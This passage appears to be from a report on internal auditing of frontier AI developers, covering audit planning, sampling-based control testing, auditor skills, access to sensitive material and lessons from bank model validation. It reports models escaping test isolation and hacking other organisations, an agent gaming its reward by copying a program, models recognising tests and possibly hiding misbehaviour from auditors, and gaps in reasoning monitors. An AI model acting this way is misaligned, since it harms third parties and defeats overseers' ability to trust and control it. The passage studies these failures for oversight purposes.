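Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the research group Epoch AI that major models came out roughly every 110 days. At this pace, a developer would release about three models between annual plans. Two auditors sharing a 600-hour engagement would need a little over ten weeks. If they started on the day of a release, they would report about five weeks before the next release. If the developer released models faster, the report could easily arrive too late.

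Findings from model-level audits are the most likely to go out of date. For example, a finding that a filter misses a certain trick may not apply to the next model. A finding about process, such as evaluation results reaching the release meeting a day late, probably still will. Annual audits therefore best suit governance and the more stable systems.

Updating the plan itself is easier because it mostly takes the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues treat an annual plan with periodic updates, such as quarterly ones, as the minimum for a frontier developer. They point to how quickly cyberattacks using Anthropic's model changed. In August 2025, the company reported that humans were still closely directing such attacks. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An audit plan written in August could have ranked autonomous attacks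 far too low by November.

Auditing the same area every quarter takes much more work and is rare even in high-risk industries. In the worked example, quarterly audits of four areas would take 9,600 hours, more than the 9,000 available for all planned work. They would also take engineers and safety staff away from their own work, and Schuett counts friction among internal audit's main limitations. Quarterly audits make more sense after a serious incident or when a model crosses a capability threshold, because the company then needs to know whether its fixes have lasted. Otherwise, the company could save time by doing one full audit and then briefly rechecking its main conclusions at each release.

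An urgent review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance, meaning a less certain conclusion based on less evidence. An incident involving AI agents could prompt one. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) noted that OpenAI had described how autonomous agents coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After such an incident, another developer's board might want to know within weeks whether its own research agents have more access than they need.

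Two auditors would together spend about 350 to 460 hours on an urgent review, so the 3,000 hours in reserve would cover six to eight such reviews. In a quiet year, the unit could use the same hours to audit five of the areas it had left out. Significant changes to the plan need the board's approval, but the chief audit executive and the board can agree in advance on what counts as significant. A sensible agreement would let the chief audit executive start an urgent review without waiting for the next board meeting.

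Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. For example, a program could compare the people who can open the model weights with those approved to do so, and alert the auditors to any difference. This saves staff from repeated requests for documents, but it is expensive to set up, and the program may handle sensitive data. Someone also has to audit the program, a problem that Minkkinen and colleagues (cited by Gomez and colleagues) call a potential "infinite regress". If managers came to depend on the alerts to control access, the auditors would be running part of the control they are supposed to check. The board also could not use this kind of software to judge whether a release decision was sensible.

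Even an urgent audit is slow compared with a release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the US government early access to their models. The order allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). An urgent audit that began when a company handed over its model would finish at least 12 days after the government's review ended. Auditors who wanted their findings to affect a release would therefore have to examine the release process beforehand, using the previous model's records.

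## Testing whether safety controls work

After the board approves an audit plan, the auditors test whether the controls it covers work. Suppose a developer has a rule that it releases no model before a named committee has reviewed the model's capability evaluations. The rule may be so badly written that a dangerous model could get through even if everyone obeyed it, or it may be a good rule that people sometimes skip. Auditors assess these problems separately because they need different tests and repairs. They use "design effectiveness" for whether a control would achieve its aim if people carried it out as written, and "operating effectiveness" for whether people carried it out as designed throughout a period, often a year.

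### Design and operation

Auditors usually check a control's design first, since there is little point in counting how often people followed a rule that doesn't work. The release rule above has several gaps. "Model" may not cover an update to a model already on sale, and "release" may not cover giving staff access months earlier. The rule also requires the committee to review the evaluations but doesn't let it block the release.

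Auditors can find gaps in safety controls by following one recent release from evaluation to launch and asking at each step what would have happened if the results had been bad. They might learn that any engineer on the release team can launch a model because the software does not check for the committee's approval, so the control depends on a busy person remembering to get it.

Suppose the company fixes all this and makes 12 releases the next year. The committee approves 11 of them beforehand. For the other, the chair is on a flight, an engineer uses an emergency override, and the committee meets the next morning. The control's design is now sound, except perhaps for the override, but the control failed to operate once.

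The White House accord seems to cover only half of this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, each company's internal team should check that controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company that read this narrowly could confirm that its committee always met without checking whether the committee could stop a release.

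### Four kinds of evidence

Auditors can ask people about a control, watch them carry it out, inspect the records, or repeat it themselves. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for external audits of US listed companies, ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest. It does not accept asking alone as enough evidence that a control works.

Asking staff about a control, which auditors call inquiry, mainly shows what they believe. If two committee members disagree about whether they can block a release, the auditors have quickly found a problem with the control's design. But a member who says "we always review the results first" may be mistaken, or may be describing the policy rather than what the committee did.

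Auditors who sit in on a meeting can establish that the committee reviewed one model properly on one day. They learn little about its other meetings, because people tend to be more careful when an auditor is in the room.

Records cover the whole period. Auditors can compare the time of each approval with the time the model went on sale, preferably using system logs, which are harder to backdate than minutes. They should start from the log of releases and look for the matching approvals, because the committee's own list of approvals would omit any model the company released without one. Even complete records cannot establish that anyone read the evaluations.

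Reperformance means carrying out the control again. The auditors take the results that the committee had, apply the safety framework themselves and see whether they reach the same decision. This is the best test of whether the committee's judgement was sound, but it is slow and doesn't show how the committee reached its decision. If the auditors agree that a model was safe to release, the committee may have studied the results carefully, or it may have approved the release without reading them and happened to be right. Auditors therefore also need the records to tell which.

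### How many tests are enough

Auditors often test a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. If a control fails at rate p, and each test is an independent random draw, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. A control that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95^59, or 4.8%, chance of passing 59 tests in a row. So after 59 clean tests, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. This means that a control with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 tests less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5%.

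| Tests in a row with no failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence | Time needed at one release every 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Below about 11% | 7.5 years |
| 59 | Below 5% | 18 years |
| 299 | Below 1% | 90 years |
| About 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 years |

As a rule of thumb, if a control passes every test, the number of tests needed is three divided by the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out. To support a claim that a control fails less than 5% of the time, an auditor needs 59 tests if it never fails and 93 if it fails once.

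The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a large population, which is often untrue of release decisions. Suppose a developer made 40 releases in a year, counting updates, and the approvals for two of them were defective. An auditor who checks 25 of the 40 will miss both defects if they are among the other 15. The chance of that is 15/40 × 14/39, or about 13%. If there were only one defective approval, the auditor would miss it 37.5% of the time. To bring the chance of missing both defects below 5%, the auditor would have to check 31 of the 40, and at that point it makes more sense to check all of them.

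### Rare and severe failures

Sampling works well for expense claims, where a few errors do not matter much, but badly for a control when a single failure could be a disaster. Suppose a filter faces 10,000 requests a year for help with a biological weapon. After 59 clean tests, the company cannot rule out that nearly 500 would get through. After 299, it cannot rule out nearly 100. Even after 30,000, it cannot rule out about one a year.

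Layering controls can reduce the number of tests an auditor needs to run, but only if the controls fail independently. If two independent controls each fail 1% of the time, both will fail together once in 10,000 times, and an auditor could test each of them about 300 times instead of testing the pair 30,000 times. But if one configuration file switches off both the filter and the monitoring, they will fail together far more often. Auditors should therefore spend some of the time they save looking for anything that could disable several layers at once.

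Auditors can also test a rarely used control by running a drill. A drill can show, before a real emergency, whether the response team can withdraw a model at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. It provides only one data point, but it often reveals simple faults such as an out-of-date phone number.

### A misuse classifier

A misuse classifier is a program that checks requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks the dangerous ones. To check its design, auditors would ask whether it covers languages other than English and every route to the model, including cloud partners. To check its operation, they would look for periods when someone had turned it off or loosened its settings. They would also use each route to send harmless test requests that the classifier should block.

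Gomez and colleagues note that classifiers miss some dangerous material at a measurable rate. That rate is hard to measure on real traffic. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 30,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing no dangerous ones, in which case auditors could read every answer and learn nothing about what the classifier misses. They would learn more by sampling more heavily from suspicious accounts and topics, and by adding test requests that experts have already labelled as dangerous or safe. The test set should include safe requests that look dangerous, because a classifier that blocks everything would score perfectly on the dangerous ones, and a product team annoyed by the blocked requests might then loosen it.

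The sampling formula does not account for attackers, who do not choose their requests at random. A classifier could pass 30,000 ordinary tests and still fail every time someone uses a particular trick, so a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 covers only requests like those in the sample. The auditors also need people to search for tricks. A search does not produce a failure rate, so the auditors can report only how thorough it was and what it found, for example that five skilled people looked for 200 hours and found nothing.

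### A capability evaluation

A low score on a capability evaluation may mean that the model is weak, or that the evaluators did not try very hard. Auditors can check how many attempts the evaluators gave the model at each task, what tools it had, and whether they counted a refusal as an inability. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, but a 98% chance in 200. An attacker who can tell a right answer from a wrong one may be willing to try 200 times. If the score was still rising when the evaluators stopped, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

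Reperformance is a good way to check an evaluation of an AI model, if the audit unit has people able to do it. The auditors would rerun some of the tasks with more attempts and better tools, to see whether the AI model crosses a threshold it did not reach in the original evaluation. Validators at banks recheck lending models in a similar way.

Scores can also be too high. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to recreate a program but copied the original instead, and still received the reward for success. The same fault in an evaluation would make a model look more skilled than it is. Auditors should therefore read records of some successes as well as failures.

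It is harder to tell whether a model recognised the test. After one of its models had attacked real systems during a test, Anthropic ran newer models through a simulation of the same situation. They took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier model, though still at rates the company called concerning, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. The models may misbehave only when they think nobody can get hurt, which would be reassuring. But because they were right that the environment was simulated, the test could not establish what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one. Anthropic is therefore cautious about generalising from the result.

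An auditor could ask the evaluators to count the runs in which the model mentions being tested, and to compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the rest. If the model mentions it in nearly every run, the evaluation is only weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use. A low count does not prove that the model was unaware of the test, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

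### The isolation of test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Different audit tests would have shown the weaknesses behind these cases, even though the cases look alike from outside.

In the simplest case, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic found all three incidents, which involved six test runs, in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs. Two of the three affected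 organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

A random sample of 299 runs would have had only a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. A sample of 30,000 would still have missed all six about 24% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would have required sampling about 55,000 runs. Yet someone could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside website from each test machine before the tests began. Anthropic lists a check of this kind among the steps that would have revealed the problem sooner, along with live monitoring and a closer reading of the logs. Auditors should generally test a barrier directly rather than wait for evidence that something got through it.

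In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. An auditor would want to know whether the July review missed the problem in those runs or never covered them, because the two faults need different fixes.

Meta's incident also happened in a test that Irregular ran. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration and that an Irregular spokesperson said the incident involved the same issue Anthropic had disclosed. Meta's auditors could have found the problem with the same connection test if Meta's contract let them into the supplier's systems, but they would have found nothing wrong by inspecting only Meta's own computers.

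OpenAI's case is harder. The company explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the isolated environment, but its models escaped by combining several previously unknown software flaws. The environment might well have passed the same validation again. A skilled team trying to break out could have found the flaws, but it might also have missed them.

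Other weaknesses at OpenAI were easier to see. The company had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for trouble. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards that customers' models have, so the isolation was containing a highly capable model without much of the usual backup. Auditors could have found the monitoring gap by comparing a list of evaluations with a list of what the monitors covered. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

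Auditors could also have traced earlier warnings to see what people did about them. An internal team had noticed an agent getting disallowed internet access in late May. Axios reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The break-in came in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed warnings to top executives months earlier, and that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep releases on time. An auditor could have learned of these concerns by simply asking staff what worried them. All of this is easier to say in hindsight, and an audit unit with 24 areas to cover might not have looked at this one in time.

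The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own cyber tests, and ABC News reports that some of them engaged in potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations. The weakness was in the design, so an auditor would have needed to ask what would stop a model that misused its access. Checking whether the models could connect to the internet would not have helped, because they were meant to be able to.

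### Writing and rating a finding

Suppose the auditors check all 40 releases in the earlier example and find the two defective approvals. Their write-up must be clear to a director who knows little about the release process. They would first state the criterion, that the committee must approve a model before release. They would then report that one update went on sale one day before the committee met and the other four days before. This happened because the release software does not check for approval and the engineers on duty thought that updates were exempt. As a result, a model that needed stronger safeguards could have reached customers without them. The finding usually ends with an agreed fix, the person responsible for it and a deadline. Here, the head of engineering might agree to change the software by 31 March so that it blocks any release without approval.

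The cause of a control's failure deserves the most care, because if the auditors write that the engineers forgot, the company will probably just send a reminder, which won't stop someone else from forgetting later.

Audit units generally rate findings on a short scale, such as high, medium and low. The rating should depend mainly on how much harm the weakness could allow. A low rating would be a mistake here, though managers may argue for one because only 5% of the approvals were late and both updates turned out to be harmless. The next model to slip through might not be harmless. Anthropic's six runs were about 0.004% of those it reviewed, but the weakness behind them let models break into three organisations.

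Ratings also determine what reaches the board. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. No board could read about each one, so someone has to decide which ones the directors hear about. Auditors could usefully check a sample of the incidents rated minor.

### Following up

The accord calls for the internal team to check that companies fix the problems they identify, and for a board committee to ensure that they do. The IIA's standards also require auditors to confirm that managers have made the agreed fixes. An email from the head of engineering saying that a fix is done counts only as inquiry. For the release software, trying to release a harmless dummy model without approval would be a better test. A few attempts are enough if they cover every route to release, because software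 with the same settings should respond the same way each time. Waiting for 59 real releases instead could take years.

When repairs are late, the chief audit executive can give the board a list of unresolved findings, with the original deadline for each repair and the number of times managers have postponed it. Managers may also accept a risk and leave the problem unrepaired. Under the IIA's standards, a chief audit executive who thinks the risk is too great for the company and cannot persuade senior management must take the matter to the board.

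The time allowed to fix a problem should depend on the danger. A deadline months away may be reasonable for fixing incomplete meeting minutes, but not for stopping an agent that is breaking into another company. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Auditors could test the 30-minute rule by checking how long after each past alert staff paused the activity or established that the alert was false.

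### Equifax

Equifax's internal auditors identified the weakness behind its data breach two years before the breach happened. *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, a 2019 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes their 2015 audit of how the company patched its software, or installed fixes for known security flaws. The auditors found a backlog of more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them on systems reachable from outside the company. Staff were missing the company's patching deadlines. The company also had no complete list of its computer systems and relied on what the auditors called an "honor system" to get patches installed.

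In March 2017, the US government warned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, software that many websites use. Equifax's policy required staff to patch such flaws within 48 hours. The security team emailed the warning to more than 400 employees, but the developer who knew that the company used Struts was not on the mailing list. Attackers got in through the flaw in May and took personal data on more than 145 million people before Equifax noticed them at the end of July.

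The subcommittee found that Equifax had not audited its patching again after 2015, and that several of the problems identified in that year's audit remained when the attackers arrived. The audit had gone well by the usual standards of the profession, since the auditors had chosen an important area, tested it and correctly concluded that the controls were inadequate. But the company was left about as exposed as it would have been without the audit.

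In a short follow-up in 2016, the auditors could have asked for the list of systems and checked the software on a few dozen of the servers that outsiders could reach. They could not have found the Struts flaw, which became public only in 2017, but they could have told the board if the list was still missing. With a complete list, the security team would have known which server to patch.

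## The technical skills auditors need

An auditor can find a late approval by comparing two dates, but rerunning a capability evaluation requires the skills to design one. The IIA allows auditors to take on only work for which they have or can acquire the necessary skills. The unit as a whole has to meet this standard, so no single auditor needs every skill. The chief audit executive compares the skills the audit plan requires with those the staff have, and must either fill any gap or tell the board how the gap limits the unit's work.

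To fill a skills gap, the chief audit executive can train staff, hire someone, pay an outside firm, or borrow an expert from elsewhere in the company as a "guest auditor". If none of these works, the auditors may have to narrow the engagement. They could tell the board, for example, that they checked when each evaluation took place but not whether it was hard enough. This narrower statement is more useful than a clean report headed "capability evaluations", which directors would probably take to cover both. Schuett lists dependence on individual auditors' skill among internal audit's main limitations, because the unit does little good if its auditors cannot recognise an ineffective practice. Such auditors might even do harm, since a clean report gives the board a reason to stop asking questions.

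### Three kinds of knowledge

Auditing an AI developer requires three kinds of knowledge, though few audits need all three equally: audit method, information technology and security, and machine learning safety, which covers how models come to behave dangerously and how to test for it.

| Knowledge | Tasks that need it | Tasks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Audit method | Choosing a sample; tracing a failure to its cause; wording a conclusion that the evidence supports | Rerunning an evaluation, or attacking a test environment, to a plan that an auditor has written |
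| Information technology and security | Checking who can open the model weights, or whether the logs are complete | Checking whether a committee received a report on time |
| Machine learning safety | Judging whether an evaluation drew out what a model can do | Checking whether staff had approval to loosen a filter |

Audit method may well be the hardest skill for AI developers to supply. Gomez and colleagues note that these companies have deep technical expertise and can attract strong candidates, but may have to learn how to run an internal audit. A talented researcher with no audit training might find an interesting flaw in one evaluation and spend six weeks on it without checking whether the other evaluations share it.

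Some checks that look simple need more than one kind of knowledge. For example, to confirm that a company released the same model its safety team tested, auditors can compare the hashes of the two model files. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and different files almost certainly have different hashes. A security auditor can do this comparison without opening either file. But a developer may compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash. Someone who understands machine learning then has to judge whether compression could also have changed the safety results.

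Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, takes a stricter view. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports his argument that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot audit a role missing from their own team. A unit of eight people could not come close to this. The rule is too strict for checks on process, since an auditor can notice that a model's test results arrived after its release without knowing how to train a model. It is more convincing for technical judgements, since an expert on biological-weapons evaluations may not be able to tell whether the company has secured its training computers properly.

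Outside help with this problem may be hard to find. Krywko describes a shortage of people qualified to audit frontier AI. Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that internal auditors often lack the specialised digital skills needed for continuous auditing. The study they cite for this, by Betti and Sarens, dates from 2021, so it is a poor guide to how well auditors understand today's AI.

### Judging a committee's decision

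Some parts of a governance audit need little technical knowledge, but others need more. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 20% of 50 tasks that test how well it works on its own. The evaluators report that a new model completed nine tasks, or 18%, and a committee accepts the report and approves the release. An auditor with no technical training sees no problem, because the report arrived five days before the meeting, the required members attended and the minutes record a discussion.

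However, according to an appendix to the report, the test software crashed during eight of the tasks, and the evaluators counted these as failures. Without those eight, the model completed nine of 42 tasks, or 21%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is easy, but the auditor has to realise that a crash may not be the model's fault. The committee may have had a good reason to accept the lower figure, since counting the crashes as failures might be fair if the model's own commands caused them. An auditor needs to know how such tests work to judge that explanation.

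A generalist can therefore establish that the committee followed its procedure, but not whether it was right to accept the report. One inexpensive solution is for the auditors to give the report to an independent specialist, ask what a careful committee would have wanted to know, and then look for those questions in the minutes. If the specialist asks about the crashes within an hour and the committee never did, the auditors have a finding about the committee, whether or not the model was safe. The specialist should not see the minutes first, because a decision often looks more reasonable to someone who has read the arguments for it.

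### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced audit

A company can employ its own auditors or outsource the whole function to another firm. It can also co-source, where its own chief audit executive runs the function and outside specialists do part of the work. Gomez and colleagues rate how serious each arrangement's problems are likely to be in four areas, so lower ratings are better.

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Information security | Cost and flexibility |
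|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors work inside the company's security systems, know how its teams behave and can track a fix for years. Their main weakness is that outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm can start quickly, brings established methods and has seen how other companies handle similar problems. But the company must either share sensitive material with the firm or accept a shallower audit, and the firm may want to sell it consulting or software. Gomez and colleagues cite surveys in which people trusted external assurance more, but this does not show that external audits are better.

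They conclude that a developer gets the most flexibility from an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. This seems right, but they may be too generous in rating co-sourcing's independence problem as low. The chief audit executive is still an employee, and can influence which specialists the company hires and what evidence those specialists see. Co-sourcing can also blur who is responsible for a finding. If an outside specialist reports a serious flaw and the in-house team softens the wording, the board should be able to read both versions.

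Monzo, a British bank that operates through an app, changed how it staffed internal audit as it grew. According to its *Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2018), it had 591,000 customers in February 2018 and had outsourced internal audit to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Its *Group Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that it had five million customers and that its audit committee had approved a move to a "hybrid" function. Gomez and colleagues report that the bank's internal audit was largely in-house by 2024.

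Monzo's experience suggests that a young company can have an audit function before it can hire a full team, but it doesn't show that in-house auditors do better work. Monzo also disclosed in its 2021 report that a regulator was investigating whether it had complied with rules on financial crime, so having internal auditors had not prevented an investigation. An AI developer would probably find the outsourced stage harder than Monzo did, because fewer firms know how to audit an AI developer than a bank, and its leaked files, unlike a bank's loan files, could help someone build a weapon.

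### When the experts know each other

Many of the people who could judge a developer's safety work are friends with those who did it. The 12-month rule covers past jobs, but friendships are harder to deal with. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access comparable to what the companies' own risk teams have. Chiodo told Krywko that such evaluators would get a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both objections apply even more to internal auditors, who are staff from the start.

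Isolating auditors from other staff would not work either. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Schuett cites a 2012 study by Stoel and colleagues that lists both technical competence and good relationships with the audited staff among the factors that improve IT audits. Staff who trust an auditor are more likely to mention a problem that no document records.

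The IIA suggests rotating auditors between parts of the company, so they get to know people without staying long enough to lose their objectivity. Monzo's *Internal Audit Charter* (2025) requires the audit committee to discuss every year whether the chief auditor is still independent and objective, once that person has been in the job for seven years. Seven years is a long time at an AI developer, so a shorter period would make more sense there.

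If a company has to choose between a competent auditor and an independent one, the better choice depends on the task. Independence should come first for checking what staff say about dates and permissions, because a generalist can compare their statements with records. Technical judgements require more knowledge. An auditor who cannot follow an evaluation has to ask the people who ran it to explain it and cannot judge their explanation, so even a formally independent auditor would depend on the audited team for every conclusion. A knowledgeable auditor who has disclosed a friendship with someone on that team may be safer, as long as an outside specialist repeats part of the work, such as rerunning five of the 30 evaluation tasks the auditor reviewed.

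### Access to sensitive material

Giving auditors unrestricted access is risky at an AI developer because each extra person who can open the model weights, or read a list of tricks that defeat the filters, could leak them. The danger varies with the material. Organisation charts and board minutes would be little use to an attacker. Written procedures are more sensitive because they describe the company's defences, and incident records are more sensitive still because they show where those defences failed. Model weights and detailed test results are the most dangerous to leak.

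Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to manage this. With tiered access, each auditor sees only what the task requires, so a generalist might read policies on the ordinary company network but never see the weights. A clean room lets technical auditors examine sensitive material without taking it away. It is a computing environment with no outside network connection, where the company has disabled the clipboard, external drives and screenshots. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, auditors may have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters.

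The bank Monzo uses a simple form of tiered access in which it may restrict highly sensitive information to its chief auditor. At an AI developer, this would help only if the chief auditor could understand the information.

Clean rooms also record everything that auditors do. If a security team under audit reads the recordings, it can work out what the auditors suspect and prepare its answers. Someone outside the audited team should therefore control the recordings.

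The third method is to limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research tested its o3 and o4-mini models for scheming and needed to read their hidden reasoning. Such limits also restrict what auditors can conclude. If a company allows 50 queries a day for ten days, the auditors can run 500 tests. Even if a control passes all of them, the auditors can claim only that it fails less than about 0.6% of the time. Before agreeing to a limit, auditors should work out how many tests they need.

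Sometimes a company refuses auditors access altogether. If it grants partial access, their conclusions depend on what they can see. In an audit of who can open the model weights, for example, auditors who see only the policies can report only what the company intends. If they also see the procedures and system documentation, they can judge whether the controls are well designed. To judge whether the controls work in practice, they need logs, interviews or a test of their own. Without these, they can give only limited assurance and have to explain what they could not check.

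METR worked under similar limits when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions, without inspecting the underlying sensitive evidence, and judged where the evidence was strong or limited. Such a review can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but it could easily miss a false answer.

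If a team refuses to give auditors evidence, the IIA requires the auditors to try to resolve the refusal with management, and the chief audit executive must take it to the board if they fail. Auditors must also decide whether the missing evidence is itself a finding. It clearly is if the security team has no log of who opened the model weights. If the team has a log but will not share it, the board should ask why letting auditors read it in a clean room would not be safe enough.

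### AI tools for auditors

AI tools can save auditors a lot of time. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026. One person reading them at ten minutes each would need about 23,500 hours, nearly twice what an audit unit of eight might have for all its audits in a year. An AI model could read every run and pass the suspicious ones to a human. The IIA encourages auditors to use software that can test all the records instead of a sample. It also requires the chief audit executive to train staff in new tools and to tell the board if poor technology limits the unit's work.

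Auditors can test a tool by planting known problems in the records. If they add 59 made-up runs in which a model reaches the internet, and the tool flags all of them, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of runs like these. They could instead read a random 299 of the runs the tool did not flag. Finding no problems would support a claim that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs contain one, but that could still be about 1,400 runs. Planted problems are therefore the better test when real ones are rare, although they cover only the kinds of problem auditors have thought of.

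An AI tool may also give a different answer when given the same instructions again, or after an update. The IIA expects auditors to gather enough evidence for another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. Auditors should therefore save their instructions to the tool, its answers and the exact version they used. They should also read the underlying records before reporting a problem.

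### Relying on the developer's own model

A developer's own model is the obvious tool for its auditors because it is already on the company's network and may be among the best available, but it may also be what they are auditing. The IIA considers information more reliable when auditors obtain it directly or from an independent source, and a model's summary of its own test runs meets neither condition.

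The model could mislead auditors. If, during a test, it mistook a real company's computers for part of the exercise, it might make the same mistake when it reads the log. A model that had learned to hide bad behaviour from evaluators might also hide it from auditors. The researchers who run the model may be able to change its instructions or read the auditors' questions, so the auditors would need a version that the audited team cannot alter or monitor.

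This matters more when the model finds no problems than when it flags one. If the model flags an agent for editing an evaluation script, an auditor can open the log and check within minutes, but there is no quick way to check a finding that 141,006 runs contain no problems. A developer's own model is therefore a good tool for finding problems but provides only weak evidence that there are none.

Having a second model review the same records would help, because auditors could then read those on which the two models disagree. They should still plant some problems, because both models might miss the same things. Sending records of weapons tests to a rival's model would create a new security risk, but the company could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers.

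Auditors also have to consider how a model behaves towards them. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that when the person appeared to be an AI lab employee, the models tended to answer more cautiously and their reasoning tended to be longer and more critical. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but that newer ones no longer do.

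If a model reasons more critically with staff than with customers, that might help auditors who use it to read logs. But testing how it treats customers from a staff account could make it look safer than it is. Auditors should run these tests from ordinary customer accounts and leave out anything that suggests who they are. Chiodo would go further and sample the model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reading random conversations does not help people anticipate new problems. Auditors could use random conversations to check how the model treats customers now, and their own tests to look for dangers no customer has yet encountered.

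## How banks audit their models

Banks have much longer experience than AI developers of having to check technical work that few people understand. A large bank relies on quantitative models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate what a contract is worth and how much the bank could lose. Most directors and auditors could not check the mathematics themselves. Bank supervisors have therefore encouraged banks to use separate groups to build a model, check it and audit the checking, much like the three lines. This is probably the closest precedent for auditing an AI developer's safety tests.

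### Validators and internal auditors

The standard account of this division is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued it. They replaced it in 2026, but the 2011 text explains each group's job in more detail.

This guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate. A model can cause losses when it is wrong, or when it is sound but people use it for a purpose it doesn't suit. For example, a house-price model built on city data might work well in cities but be useless for valuing farms.

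Validators, the people who check a model, should generally have no responsibility for building or using it and no stake in whether it passes. The agencies wanted them to provide "effective challenge", which requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the incentive if their bonus depends on a launch, the competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and the influence if managers ignore their objections. Banks cannot rely on a model's users to object instead, because users seldom dispute errors that benefit them.

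Validators examine whether a model's design and assumptions make sense. While the bank is using the model, they compare it with other models of the same thing. They also back-test it by comparing its forecasts with what later happened. For example, a bank can back-test its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If the bank sets its daily VaR at the 95% level, losses should exceed it on 5% of days, or 12 or 13 days in a 250-day trading year. If they exceed it on 50 days, something is wrong with the model.

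Internal auditors assess whether a bank's model validation is independent and complete, and whether the bank acts on it. They do not repeat the validation. To judge independence, they look at the validators' incentives, skills and standing in the bank. To judge completeness, they compare the bank's list of models with the models it actually uses, and check that each validation happened on time. They also trace the validators' past objections to see whether the bank changed the model or restricted its use. An auditor who has done some of the validation should not assess the overall system.

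Suppose a loan model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and 4% do. Validators should discover this. If the model is still in use a year later, auditors should find out why. The validators may never have received the default figures, or the lending department may have ignored their report of the problem.

The Federal Reserve and OCC were fairly flexible about independence. They accepted that a model's developers may be the best people to do some of the validation, as long as someone independent reviews it critically and does further tests. They also wanted banks to judge independence by "actions and outcomes" as well as by who reports to whom. They suggested looking for cases in which validation had led to changes, as evidence of its influence. A validation team that has never brought about a change to a model deserves an auditor's attention, even if its reporting line is perfect.

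### What changed in 2026

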